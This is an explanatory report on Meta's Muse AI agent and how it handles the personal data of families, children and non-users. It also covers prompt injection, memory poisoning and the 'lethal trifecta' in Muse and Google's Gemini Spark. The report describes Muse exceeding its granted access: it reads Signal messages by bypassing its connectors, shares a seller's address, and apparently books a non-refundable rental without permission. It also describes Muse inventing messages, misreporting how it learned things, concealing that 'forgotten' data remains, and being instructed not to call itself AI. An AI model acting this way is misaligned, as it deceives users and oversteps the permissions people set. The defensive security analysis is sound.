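The Confidential VM is meant to stop Meta from looking inside the machine, as it can with the current version. It would encrypt the whole machine, including the user's data and conversations, with a key that only the user holds. In his August essay, Zuckerberg said people should have a private mode for personal agents in which "even Meta" could not see their information.

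This is hard because a computer normally has to decrypt data before it can work on it. Many services encrypt files in storage or in transit over the internet, but the company that runs the computer can still read them while a program is using them. The Confidential VM would run in a trusted execution environment, SiliconANGLE reported. This is a protected area of a computer's processor and memory that the rest of the machine can't read. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, says such an area can shut out even the machine owner's software.

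Before sending any data, the user's app also checks a signed report from the remote machine to confirm that it is a genuine protected machine. Meta already uses similar technology for some AI features in WhatsApp. It said that nobody between the user's device and the protected machine in that system, including Meta, should be able to read the data.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) described a weakness that its outside audit found in the system's signed reports. An attacker who broke into one protected machine could have kept its report and used it repeatedly to pass off a fake server as real. People's phones would then have sent their messages to the attacker. Meta addressed the problem, but the case shows that the approach can fail even if no one at Meta intends to read the messages, and that independent checks are worth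 having before millions of people rely on it.

Muse is also more complicated than a WhatsApp feature. The Muse Spark model may currently run outside the user's VM. If it does, locking the VM wouldn't be enough, because the most revealing parts of a conversation could still pass through machines that Meta can read. Meta would have to protect the data wherever the model processes it.

As far as public accounts show, Meta had not delivered the Confidential VM when Muse launched in the EU on 7 December. Meta had promised it in September for "later this year", and on 25 September Fried described it as "soon-to-be-available". GeekRadar's account of the privacy controls at launch described those of the standard Secure VM and did not mention a new version. Meta then had just over three weeks to meet its deadline.

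Even a perfect Confidential VM would solve only part of the problem the child safety groups raised. It would stop Meta from reading a mother's conversations about her daughter, but Muse would still have the information and could send it to the wrong person. It wouldn't stop a Muse Charm from recording, either. Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, told Fried that Meta's devices with built-in cameras and microphones would remain a privacy risk to people nearby, however confidentially the company processed the data.

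A Confidential VM could also make it harder to catch children who get past the age check. If a thirteen-year-old tells Muse about her eighth-grade homework, Meta could in principle notice and close the account, but with a Confidential VM it couldn't read the conversation. Meta could still run a check inside the protected machine that reports only that a user seems to be a child, but then the machine would no longer keep everything from Meta.

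## What does Muse record about children and others who never signed up?

Muse keeps a page about each person in its user's life, including people who have never used it, and updates these pages every hour. Booth reported this in TIME on 6 October after a review of the agent's internal instructions, and Meta did not dispute the findings. Users can open the files on their own Muse, but the other people in those files can't, and they have no known way to correct or delete what Muse has written about them. Booth does not describe a page about a child, but he mentions no exception for children.

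### What TIME found in the instructions

Along with its user's requests, Muse follows written instructions from Meta, which include directions for mapping the user's relationships. Wilkins, citing WIRED, quoted an instruction to maintain a "page for every person in the user's life". Taken literally, that would include the user's children, their friends and the piano teacher. Muse fills these pages with material from chats, messages and emails it has read. A page can include how the user met the person, which interests they share and what they have argued about, as well as "tensions and alliances" within their social group.

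The instructions are in files and session logs that users can open through Muse's file browser, so TIME didn't need a leak from inside Meta to read them, although Booth doesn't explain exactly how the magazine got its copy. WIRED got its material from Karan Joshi, an AI safety researcher who extracted Muse's instructions. Meta has said that users' access to the files is intentional and not a breach. David Singleton wrote on X that the company wanted people to be able to "explore the internals of the system". That openness counts in Meta's favor, since it let outsiders check how Muse works, but Booth doubted that most users knew the files were there.

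The instructions are better evidence of what Meta wants Muse to do than of what it does, because AI models don't follow every instruction perfectly. An hourly update may also add nothing about a relative who hasn't been in touch recently. Still, Meta's reply supports the main finding. A spokesperson told TIME that Muse remembers what matters to its user, "including information about others that you choose to share", so that it can be a helpful assistant.

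Much of this makes Muse worth having. At the launch, Meta (2026) promoted Muse's ability to act on details that a user had mentioned only once. Eli Tan of the New York Times called Muse the "most useful AI app I had ever used", according to Wilkins. TIME calls the pages a "dossier", but a satisfied user might call them notes.

### Nudges and inside jokes

Muse also studies its user. Every night it analyzes the day's conversations, and it is supposed to work out goals that the user has "not said out loud". It tracks which prompts get a response. Booth quoted the instructions' hypothetical example of the kind of observation Muse should record: "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM."

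A nudge can be harmless, and a father who ignores his phone until the children are asleep may be glad to get a 10:15 reminder about a permission slip. Knowing his routine would also help a company sell him something when he was tired, and Zuckerberg expects Meta to earn fees from what Muse's users buy. Booth reported no case of Muse using this knowledge that way.

The anonymized insights Meta collects from users' agents can include when nudges are most persuasive. A spokesperson said Meta uses the insights to improve the product as a whole and doesn't pass them directly from one user's machine to another. Removing names doesn't limit how persuasive Muse becomes, because Meta can learn what works on tired parents without knowing who they are.

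Under other instructions, Muse should "strengthen your relationship" with the user by adapting how it talks and by noticing inside jokes and memorable phrases. One passage reads, "You are not a chatbot. You are becoming someone." When Muse speaks aloud, it must never refer to itself as "AI" and should avoid mentioning that it lacks emotions or isn't human.

These instructions are all about the user, and nothing in TIME's account directs Muse to influence the other people it keeps pages on. But a fifteen-year-old who gets past the age check becomes a user, and Muse would be instructed to build the same relationship with her. A younger child might hear it talking in the car. His mother knows what Muse is because she installed it, but a five-year-old may not realize that the friendly voice is AI, and Muse is instructed not to call itself that. The experts' worry about emotional attachment therefore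 has some support in the product Meta already offers, as well as in what Muse Charm might become.

### A hypothetical child with no account

Suppose a mother called Dana gives Muse access to her email, calendar and photos. Her ten-year-old son, Theo, has never used the app. The contents of Dana's accounts are typical of many families.

| Subject | What Dana's accounts contain | What Muse might infer |
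|---|---|---|
| School | Newsletters, a report card, and a calendar entry for reading support every Wednesday | Which school Theo attends, what grade he is in, and that he finds reading hard |
| Health | Pharmacy receipts, and a clinic appointment every second Tuesday | That he has a long-term condition, and perhaps which one |
| Friends | A birthday invitation to eight parents, and photos of the same three boys | Who his closest friends are, and which boy has stopped appearing |
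| Location | Soccer practice at 4:30 on Thursdays, and photos with the place stored in the file | Where he usually is at a given hour, and when Dana isn't with him |

Some of the information in the table might not end up on a page about Theo. Booth listed chats, messages and emails as the material for the pages, and didn't mention calendars or photos. Perhaps Muse looks at those only when a task requires them. This may make little difference in practice, since clinics and soccer clubs also email their appointments and schedules.

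Before a sleepover, the mother of Theo's friend Ravi emails Dana to explain that Ravi has epilepsy and what to do if he has a seizure. Ravi's mother has never used Muse and doesn't know that Dana does. If Muse follows its instructions, it may start a page about Ravi that includes his epilepsy. Meta's rule against training on private messages doesn't prevent this.

The record could also help Ravi. If Dana asked Muse to plan a trip to a laser tag arena, it might remind her that flashing lights can trigger seizures in some people. Ravi's mother would probably be grateful for that, but she might be unhappy to learn that the same page also recorded that he had quarreled with Theo in March, or that the other boys no longer invited him to things.

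### Whose consent covers Theo and Ravi?

Critics say that users can consent to sharing only their own information, but Muse also takes in a great deal of other people's. Wilkins wrote that users sign away the privacy rights of their friends and family along with their own. EPIC has focused on how much data Muse collects. In its October critique, Calli Schroeder joked that Meta marketed Muse to "collect as much data as possible", with the words crossed out. The two complaints are connected because an inbox consists largely of what other people have written, so Muse collects more information about people who were never asked as it reads more of the inbox.

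Before the agent came out, Public Citizen, an American consumer group, made a similar objection to an earlier Meta product with the Muse name and to other technologies that Meta was reportedly considering. It called Meta's approach to privacy "upside down" because consumers had to find and disable complicated settings after the fact. It added that bystanders "often have no meaningful opportunity to consent at all". The criticism was partly about cameras and biometric data, such as images of faces, and wasn't aimed at an agent that reads email, but the reasoning applies fairly well to people like Ravi's mother.

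Meta's answer to TIME was that users "choose to share" information about others. That describes Dana reasonably well when she types a sentence about Theo into the chat, but less well when she connects an inbox with eleven years of email. She has made one choice, probably to get help with a flight or a dentist's appointment, and she can't remember everything other people have told her in that time.

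Dana has a good claim to decide for Theo. Parents give children's details to schools, doctors and summer camps all the time, and nobody expects a ten-year-old to sign the forms. Her claim gets weaker as he grows up. At sixteen he might reasonably object to a page about his breakup, even if his mother had mentioned it to Muse only to ask how to cheer him up. Her claim is weaker still for Ravi, who isn't her son. If Theo's parents have separated, her consent may not be enough even for Theo, because his father might have said no.

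Still, it would be unreasonable to demand consent for every mention of another person. People constantly talk about their friends and relatives, and they couldn't ask for advice about a family argument without mentioning their family. Ravi's mother expected Dana to remember what she wrote and perhaps to tell her husband. The objection is strongest where Muse uses the email in a way its sender would not have expected, such as filing it with notes about her son's quarrels.

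The number of non-users Muse has pages about is hard to estimate. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, suggested that Meta's 3.9 billion users could feed Muse's memory. That figure is an upper limit because it includes everyone who uses Meta's apps. Booth counted only about 4 million Muse users at the time. If each of them had pages about 25 people, Muse would hold 100 million pages. Many would describe the same people, or people who use Muse themselves, so there would be fewer than 100 million non-users, but they could still easily outnumber users.

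### Don't address books and photo apps already do this?

Meta's defenders could reply that all of this information was already on Dana's devices. Her address book lists Ravi's mother, her email is searchable, and her photo app can probably group pictures of Theo by his face. The companies behind these services also hold the data, and most parents accept that without much thought.

This is a good reply to anyone who objects only to Muse having access to the email about Ravi, because Dana's email provider already stores the same message. It's a weaker reply to the objection about the page, because Muse does several things with the message that a search box doesn't.

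If Dana searches her email for "Ravi", she gets a list of messages and has to read them. Muse reads messages without being asked and collects what it finds in one place. Someone who picked up Dana's unlocked laptop could always have pieced together Ravi's medical history and friendships in an afternoon. With that information already on a page, it might take a minute.

Muse also draws conclusions, which is probably its biggest difference from an address book. An address book contains only what somebody has entered, but an agent might work out from a missed party and a worried email to a teacher that Theo is falling out with his friends. Joshi told WIRED that Meta seemed to want to understand users' real relationships, and that the company was "trying to know you like a friend".

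Some of these conclusions will be wrong. Muse might assume the clinic appointments every second Tuesday are for therapy when they are for allergy shots. A wrong guess about a boy's mental health could stay on his page for years, whereas a wrong phone number soon causes a problem that somebody notices. Muse might act on the guess by suggesting a quieter birthday party or drafting an overly anxious email to his teacher. Dana would have a chance to catch the email, but she might never notice that Muse had left out livelier parties.

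Memory matters more for children than for adults because children change so quickly. A note that Theo is afraid of dogs and can't sleep without a light is useful when he's six but would embarrass him at fourteen. Hourly updates could help if Muse replaces old facts with new ones. But Muse can replace a fact only when newer information shows that it's out of date, and teenagers don't usually email their mothers when they outgrow a fear.

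An assistant can have a memory without drawing this kind of conclusion. Mistral, a French AI company, says in *What is the Memories feature?* that its assistant, Vibe, remembers only what users explicitly tell it in their prompts and isn't meant to recall what those prompts imply. Under that rule, an assistant could remember that Theo has a nut allergy because Dana typed it in, but it shouldn't conclude from her questions that he is lonely. The rule wouldn't protect everybody, since Dana could also type in everything she knows about Ravi. It would also make an agent less capable, because one that never inferred anything couldn't offer the unprompted help that Meta advertises.

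### Can a non-user or a parent see, correct or delete a page?

A parent who uses Muse can see what it has written, including about their child. Dana can open the files in the file browser or ask Muse to export a copy. If the page says Theo is in therapy when he isn't, she can presumably tell Muse in the chat. She can also ask it to forget specific things. Meta's spokesperson pointed to this last option when TIME asked about the dossiers, and said that each person "stays in control of their Muse".

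Asking Muse to forget a fact doesn't necessarily erase the message in which Dana first shared it. Muse has instructions not to tell users that the original "may remain visible in the chat", and not to present this as something it failed to erase. Meta may have had an innocent reason, such as not wanting people to confuse Muse's memory with their own chat history, which they can see for themselves. But Dana could reasonably believe that the fact was gone. If she had told Muse that Theo still wet the bed, and later asked it to forget, his older sister might find the message on the family tablet.

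Ravi's parents can do much less. Booth described controls for users only, and Krištopaitytė wrote that people who don't use Muse have "no way to opt out". Ravi's parents could ask Dana to look at the page and have Muse forget what's on it, but they would first have to know that she uses Muse, and they wouldn't learn that from an ordinary email exchange. Theo's father would have the same problem if he lived elsewhere and Dana didn't want to show him the page.

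They would also have to ask more than one person. A child's grandparents, his soccer coach and the parents of a dozen classmates may each have a separate page about him in their Muse accounts, and deleting one page does not affect the others. The pages could also differ in accuracy, so Ravi's coach might have a page about him that is badly wrong even if Dana's is correct.

The law might give Ravi's parents some help, although the main US children's privacy law is about data that companies collect from children, not data about them that other adults provide. Even without a legal order, Meta could instruct Muse not to keep pages about anyone under 18, or to record only practical facts about them, such as allergies and shoe sizes. Muse might not always follow such an instruction, and it would often have to guess who was a child, but the instruction would probably still remove much of what Ravi's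 mother would object to.

A central request form, where parents could ask Meta to find and delete every page about their child, would be harder to build. Meta would have to search millions of users' private files for a boy called Ravi and check that it had found the right Ravi. Once the Confidential VM arrives, Meta couldn't do that search from outside.

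## Has Muse kept to the access people gave it?

Muse hasn't always kept to the access its users thought they had given it. Reuters found that it could read messages from Signal, an encrypted messaging app, through general phone and computer permissions. In a separate failure, security researchers could open thousands of pages that users had shared through Muse. It's still unclear whether Muse has ever shown one user another's bank details, as a Meta employee feared. Meta says Muse made up many of the messages that looked like mix-ups between users.

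When Muse mentions something it shouldn't know, there are three likely explanations. Data may have leaked from another person's account, Muse may have made the text up (hallucination), or the user may have granted a permission without noticing how much it covered. These can look the same to the user. A mother who gets an unexpected message about a babysitter can't easily tell whether the babysitter is another family's, made up, or her own, mentioned in an email she forgot Muse could read.

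### Warnings before the launch

Meta released Muse on 8 September despite concerns inside the company that the assistant mismanaged its access to sensitive personal data, according to Reuters' *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps To Send Emails* (2026). One staff complaint was that Muse exposed iCloud photos after a request about a child's birthday party.

An agent planning a party may have a good reason to look for a picture, perhaps for the invitation. But a parent's photo library usually holds years of pictures of their own and other people's children, and letting Muse open it for one task doesn't mean the parent wants it to show those pictures to anyone. Invented text can't explain this case, so the more likely causes are a permission that covered more than the user realized or a mistake in how Muse used that permission.

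Meta's engineers were also worried about the machines Muse runs on, and they rushed to fix them because of "a sudden spike in reported KVM escapes", according to an internal post that Koebler obtained. Three senior executives told the infrastructure team about the spike on 18 September. KVM is the Linux software that runs the virtual machines. In an escape, an agent breaks out of its own machine and can reach the system underneath or other users' machines. At least one of the weaknesses was related to a Linux flaw that came to light in July. Meta's teams responded partly by limiting which network addresses the agents' machines could contact.

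An escape is one way that data could cross between accounts, but nobody has linked any of the failures below to one.

The executives' post is good evidence that the security work was hurried. The more serious charge, that managers wanted quick fixes to avoid delaying the launch, comes from one anonymous source.

### The columnist's private messages

The first widely reported user complaint came from Jason Aten, a columnist at Inc. magazine. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* recounted it on 23 September. Aten had been chatting with his podcast co-host, Stephen Robles, about the new iPhones. Moments later, Muse sent him a notification suggesting the conversation would make a good column and offering to do the research. It also pointed out a message from his editor about having a column ready for Monday.

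Aten wrote that he had never given Muse permission to read his messages and remembered explicitly refusing it access. A week later, Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, said the company did not believe Muse had read the messages without Aten's consent.

Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, tested whether Aten's account was technically possible. Manton Reece added code to a Mac app he develops to try to open the database where Apple's Messages app stores conversations. macOS blocked it because the app didn't have a permission called Full Disk Access. He then tried to get in through another program that did have that permission, and macOS displayed a prompt asking him to confirm, which he thought Aten would have noticed. Reece was fairly confident that Muse doesn't read the database without permission, but added that it was very hard to work out afterward what had gone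 wrong.

Muse wrongly told Aten that it had read his notifications, an explanation Reece described as a hallucination. A user who asks Muse how it learned something therefore can't rely on the answer.

In November, Reuters found that Muse could also read messages on a Mac through the computer's accessibility and screenshot tools, a route Reece didn't test. Apple offers the accessibility settings to help people with disabilities operate their computers. An app that can see the screen doesn't need to open the database, so Aten could have refused Muse access to his messages and still let it see the screen where they appeared. Both he and Stone would then have been telling the truth as they understood it, though nobody has shown that this happened.

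An unnoticed permission is the best explanation of the three. The messages were real and Aten's own, so neither invention nor a mix-up between accounts would explain how Muse had information about them.

Apple made the main fix in the week of 18 November, when it changed macOS to give people more control over how agents use their data. According to Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026), the update restricted the accessibility route and added permissions specifically for agents.

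### A buyer at the seller's door

Matt Robb, who makes YouTube videos about technology, let Muse handle a sale on Facebook Marketplace. Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed on a price, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup. The buyer came to the building and waited. Robb said he learned about it only afterward, when Muse told him, and he then instructed it to check with him before agreeing to any more pickups.

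Robb had clearly given Muse permission to deal with buyers, but it's less clear whether that included permission to share his address. David Singleton of Meta replied that he had contacted Robb privately to investigate. He added that when Meta had looked into similar reports, it had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly.

Sood (2026) noted in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that this reply didn't explain Robb's case, but that his screenshots didn't prove Muse had exceeded its permissions. That seems right, since Robb may have approved more than he realized, or Muse may have read too much into a general instruction. A real buyer turned up, so Muse didn't invent the arrangement.

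The difference matters to users because, Reuters reported, Meta's terms of service hold them responsible for what their agent does. It also matters to their families, who share the address. A couple selling a crib their daughter has outgrown might be happy to let Muse haggle over the price but would want to know before a stranger came to the house.

People also reported in September that outsiders could take control of Muse. Besides the flaw in the Mac app, which Meta fixed within a day, Bode repeated a claim from social media, which is weak evidence, that someone could get administrator access to Muse's machine by pretending to be another Muse agent. Patrick Wardle, a more authoritative critic who demonstrated the Mac flaw, said it was as if Meta hadn't thought about security at all, though the rush before the launch suggests that Meta did think about it late in the process.

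### Shared conversations that strangers could open

The clearest confirmed exposure of private data came to light on 20 October. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information*, reported that researchers at the security firm Claroc could open pages from more than 6,800 links Muse had generated.

Muse let users share a page, such as a copy of a conversation, through a web link containing the conversation's title and a random string of characters. Many services protect shared files this way, because a stranger has almost no chance of guessing the random string.

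But strangers could find the links without guessing, because when somebody opened one, its full address went into a dataset of visited web addresses that researchers can search. Claroc's team searched for addresses in the format Muse used and found other people's conversations. They had expected this to take real effort, but wrote that "it took one query".

The pages contained loan applications, bank transactions, income details, company revenue documents and a workplace vacation calendar. Users had given permission to share each page, presumably with a friend or colleague, but not to publish it. So real data reached people it wasn't meant for because of a weakness in how the links worked, although Muse hadn't confused one account with another.

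Meta told the technology site Ars Technica that it had turned the feature off. This stops the problem from growing but doesn't remove copies people had already made. Wilkins doesn't mention family information among the pages, but a parent might well have used the feature to send a grandparent a child's medical schedule, and that link would have been just as easy to find.

### What Meta's employees reported in November

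On 18 November, Reuters published the largest collection of complaints so far, and a state investigation followed. Its reporter reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by Muse. Many came from a group where staff report problems to the team building the agent. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) summarized further cases from the same investigation, including the coffee table and the Airbnb booking described below.

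| What the employee reported | What the employee said about access | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Two bank balances in a chat about fishing | Had never shared a bank account with Muse | Probably invented text, but another user's data remains possible |
| A message about a childcare request | Had not made the request | The same, with less detail to judge by |
| An offer to message a seller about a coffee table | Said it was "not my conversation" | Invented text or another user's data |
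| A reminder to answer a sister on Signal | Had definitely not granted access to other apps, and did not recall being asked | A permission she hadn't noticed |
| A non-refundable Airbnb booking | Had not given permission | Unclear |

Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts called the examples "isolated incidents". He said Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant, and that many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations Meta had already addressed.

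His answer doesn't settle the Airbnb case. Muse is supposed to ask before it spends money, so if the booking was real, either that step failed or the employee approved the booking without noticing. Muse also told staff about orders they had never placed, so it may have made up the booking too. The employee's card statement would show whether the booking was real.

### Invented, or somebody else's?

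The bank message is the most alarming of these cases because it is so specific. The employee was using Muse to follow the weather and tides for fishing when it gave him "two bank updates": $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He wrote, "I'm afraid it's sending other's bank info to me."

An unnoticed permission can't explain this case, because the balances weren't his. If Muse had picked up an alert from a banking app on his phone, the balances would have been his own.

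The remaining explanations are invention or a leak. In early November, before the story came out, a member of Meta's Superintelligence team told colleagues that Muse has built-in prompts that push it to contact users between conversations, and that it appeared to make something up when it had nothing real to tell them. He said these inventions tended toward "the most uncomfortable topics", such as money and security. In other cases, Muse had given people updates on their Bitcoin balances.

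The employee's explanation is plausible. A language model can make up a bank's name and an exact balance as easily as a rough figure, so the cents don't make the balance more likely to be real. He was also writing to colleagues, not the press, which makes his explanation somewhat more credible than a public statement. But he said only that Muse "appeared" to be hallucinating.

News reports differ on how firmly Meta has established this. Ma (2026), in *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'*, wrote that the stray messages "were confirmed as hallucinations". Reuters, whose investigation Ma was summarizing, could not establish whether Muse was giving out other people's information or inventing it, and Roberts said only that "many" of the messages were hallucinations. Meta could presumably settle this by searching its records for a user with those two balances, but it hasn't published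 the result of any such search.

The coffee table message is a little harder to dismiss, because its offer to contact a seller reads like part of a real errand. The employee who received it worried about a "possible cross-account context leak". But a model trained on many ordinary conversations could also have made up the errand.

Whether Muse invented the request or it came from another account matters more for the childcare message than for the coffee table. If Muse invented it, no real child was involved, but if it came from another account, a stranger at Meta learned something about how a real family looks after its children, and that family probably still doesn't know. Another employee got an unexpected question about parents' control over access to their child's data, which could also have been invented or come from another account.

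Even invented messages can do harm. A father who reads that someone has canceled his son's after-school pickup might leave work to collect him. After several false alarms, he may ignore a true one. This failure is also partly a design choice, because the built-in prompts lead Muse to contact people without a reason, which gives it more chances to invent things.

### How Muse read Signal messages without breaking the encryption

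Signal uses end-to-end encryption. When the employee's sister sent her a message, the sister's phone scrambled it so that only the employee's devices could unscramble it. Signal's servers passed it along but couldn't read it, and neither could anyone who intercepted it.

But the employee's phone had to unscramble the message so she could read it. Signal then passed the text to Android, Google's phone software, to show as a notification at the top of the screen or on the lock screen. Android users can give an app access to their notifications, including those from other apps such as Signal. An app with that access can read the message because it has already been unscrambled.

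Reuters confirmed this route with the help of Signal's staff and the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies the effects of AI on society. Muse fetched the text of Signal messages through notification access on an Android phone and through the accessibility and screenshot tools on a Mac. The same requests failed on an iPhone. The tests didn't reproduce everything the employee saw, because the testers asked Muse to read the messages, whereas she got her reminder without asking.

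In both successful tests, Muse bypassed the connector tool that lets users choose which services it may access. A user who saw that Signal wasn't on the list of connected services could reasonably conclude that Muse couldn't read it.

Accounts differ on how Muse gets access to users' notifications. One of the employee's colleagues found that Muse had it by default on Android. A Meta spokesperson said that Android users must opt in, and that the option isn't specific to Muse. The spokesperson also said that employees use different versions of Muse from the public's, which might explain the disagreement. Or people may agree to it while tapping through the initial setup and soon forget. Reuters found that Muse was relying on permissions from that setup.

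Meta is right that a permission existed, but the employee's complaint is still fair. She may have agreed to let an app see her notifications without realizing that this covered her sister's private messages. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users* warned that agents may behave unexpectedly once people have given them access to a lot of personal data.

Notification access also covers more than messages. On a parent's phone, previews might come from the school's app, the pharmacy, the bank and a teenager who has just been through a breakup. The employee's sister, or that teenager, may have chosen Signal because it's private.

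Reuters' tests indicated that the problem was continuing in November and could be affecting other people. Users can stop Muse from seeing their messages through notifications by turning off its notification access in Android's settings, or by hiding the text of messages in previews. Muse would then be less able to remind them about things, which is presumably what the permission is for.

### How common are these failures?

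Nobody outside Meta can say whether Muse has kept to the access people gave it. The employees' posts aren't enough to calculate a failure rate. Two dozen complaints would be a lot from a hundred users but very few from fifty thousand, and nobody has published how many employees use Muse or how many conversations they have had with it.

The posts could make Muse look worse than it is. Staff use the feedback group to report problems, so they have no reason to describe days without any. Employees can also use some functions that aren't available to the public, and their testing is meant to catch faults before customers run into them.

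Reports from Meta's employees could also make Muse look better than it is. Employees are more likely than most people to recognize a stray message as a possible leak, check their phone's permissions and know whom to tell. An ordinary user might just delete the message. Even a fault that affected only one in 10,000 of the people who downloaded Muse would reach about 1,000 people.

Some companies are restricting AI agents without waiting for better figures. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said the bank wouldn't let agents get into customers' accounts and act for them. Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping in its store, although it may also have a commercial reason to keep a rival's shopping assistant out.

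## Do Google's Gemini Spark and other agents carry the same risks?

Gemini Spark, Google's personal AI agent, carries most of the same risks as Muse. An attacker can target any agent that reads private data, takes in text from strangers and can send information out, and both products do all three. Google also seems to give users less choice than Meta over whether their data trains its models. The risks specific to Meta come mainly from its additions to the basic design, such as Jolly, Muse Charm and the pages about people in a user's life.

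### How prompt injection works

An agent's language model receives the user's request, the company's instructions and the text of any emails or web pages as one long sequence. The model can't reliably tell which parts come from someone entitled to give it orders. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by planting instructions in text that the agent will read.

For example, suppose a father asks his agent to summarize the newsletter from his daughter's school. As a joke, the parent who edits it has added a line in white text on a white background, asking any AI program to finish with a fact about penguins. The father can't see the line, but the agent reads it and ends the summary with a penguin fact. This does no harm, but a stranger who knows his email address could send him a message that uses the same method to ask the agent for his private emails.

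In prompt injection, the user has done nothing wrong and may never see the instruction, unlike in jailbreaking, where users try to get a model to break its own rules.

Engineers can't simply make agents ignore every instruction they come across, because many are useful. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that is summarizing a report about a software problem, finds that the problem depends on another one, and so reads both reports. A parent would likewise want an agent to buy boots if they are on the school's packing list. Whether an agent should follow an instruction depends on who wrote it and how far it changes the task, but agents have trouble establishing where an instruction came from.

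The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an AI industry body, describes "memory poisoning", in which an attacker gradually plants false information in an agent's memory. The agent may act on it long after the original message is gone. Muse has a long memory, so a false note about who collects a child from school could still affect what it does months later.

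### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) identified three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If any one is missing, the theft fails, because the attacker has nothing to steal, no way to reach the agent, or no way to get the data out.

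A family inbox alone provides two of the three: private data, such as messages from the school counselor, and untrusted content, such as spam. The third, a way to send data out, is easy to overlook. An agent can leak data by sending an email, but also by opening a web page, because the address it requests can contain information.

The problem is much older than Muse. Willison listed attacks of this kind that researchers had reported since 2023 against products including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Microsoft Copilot, Slack, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude app. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route attackers could use to extract data. But every new tool an agent can use may open another route.

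Willison is also skeptical of filters that supposedly catch 95% of attacks. Someone trying to steal data can keep rewording an attack until it gets past the filter. A 95% catch rate would be fine for a spam filter, because the spam it misses is mostly a nuisance.

OpenAI offers ChatGPT users a Lockdown Mode, which Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* discussed in June 2026. The mode limits the outgoing requests that could carry sensitive data to an attacker, but it doesn't stop ChatGPT from reading a malicious instruction. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode wasn't for everyone, since it makes ChatGPT less useful. The same limits would make a personal agent even less useful, because it has to send something out to order a raincoat or answer a teacher.

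### Does Muse follow Meta's own rule?

Meta turned Willison's idea into a rule for developers almost a year before it launched Muse. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs", or large language models. Until researchers can reliably detect it, Meta advised, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in a single session:

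- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

Meta illustrated the rule with an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which receives a spam message telling it to forward the user's private mail. A developer could let Email-Bot read only messages from trusted senders, or give it no access to real private data. Or the developer could let it read everything, but let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

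Muse has all three properties in ordinary use. To order a raincoat, it may read a school's email and a shop's web page, use a mother's private information and place the order. It therefore exceeds the basic limit of two in Meta's rule. But the rule makes an exception for agents that need all three if they are supervised, through either a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". Muse's approval requests for emails and purchases fit this exception.

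It's harder to say whether the exception covers actions that Muse takes without asking. SiliconANGLE reports that Sentinel looks for an existing policy that allows such an action, and David Singleton has said that either the user or the system may have given that permission. This check could count as validation if Sentinel is reliable, and it helps that Meta runs Sentinel separately from Muse. But Mathrubhumi reported that prompt injection attacks occasionally got past the guardrails in tests before the launch, though Meta may have fixed those weaknesses since.

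An attacker could also exploit a standing permission. A hidden instruction in an email might make Muse post a medical appointment on a calendar that several families share, and Sentinel could find a policy that allows the update.

Microsoft had a similar problem with an agent called Copilot Cowork. As Willison explained in May 2026, the agent could email its own user without approval. Researchers found that opening an email sent through this seemingly low-risk action could leak links to the user's files.

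The travel assistant Meta gives as an example has stricter limits than Muse. It asks for confirmation of any action, such as a reservation, and can visit only certain web addresses. Meta acknowledged that some popular uses would be hard to fit into the rule, including "a background process where human-in-the-loop is disruptive or ineffective". Muse is partly such a process, because it keeps working after its user closes the app.

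The rule also applies to one session at a time, assuming that a new session starts without the earlier text. Muse's memory complicates this, because something it read on Monday could still influence what it does on Thursday.

Muse therefore follows the rule for emails and purchases, but only through the exception. For tasks its user has already authorized, it follows the rule only if Sentinel can reliably stop misuse of those permissions.

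### What Google's documents reveal about Gemini Spark

Google announced Gemini Spark at its I/O developer conference on 19 May 2026, according to Digital Applied's *Gemini Spark* (2026). Gizmodo's *Google Comes for OpenClaw With Gemini Spark, a Personal AI Agent* presented it as a large company's answer to OpenClaw, the agent Meta modeled Muse on. Google gave Spark to trusted testers first. Duke University's *Meet Gemini Spark* (2026) reported that by 27 May it was starting to reach US subscribers to the AI Ultra plan.

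In July, Google began offering Gemini Spark to its AI Pro subscribers in Australia. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) invited busy parents to imagine someone sorting through "scattered school emails" so they never missed a permission slip deadline. Google therefore expects the agent to handle children's information.

Gemini Spark can draw on a user's Gmail, Calendar, Drive, location and earlier chats, and on other apps the user connects. If it works through the user's own Chrome browser, it can reach every site where they have signed in, which might include the portal with their child's grades. It can also use saved passwords with the user's permission.

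Google's help page *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* says the agent should ask before it sends messages, changes data, makes purchases or submits web forms. However, it can take some actions without confirmation, such as making bulk changes to a person's private to-do lists in Google Tasks.

Google acknowledges the limits of these safeguards. It calls Gemini Spark "an experimental feature in early development", says supervision is the most important protection, and advises people to avoid tasks involving information they consider sensitive. This advice fits poorly with the advertisement for parents, because emails from a school may well mention a child's health or behavior, and the appeal of an agent that works while the phone is locked is that nobody has to supervise it.

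For some tasks, Gemini Spark uses a browser on Google's computers. Google saves that browser's cookies for future sessions, including cookies that keep a user signed in to websites. Another remote computer can keep files with sensitive data from connected apps. Users can delete the cookies and files in the settings.

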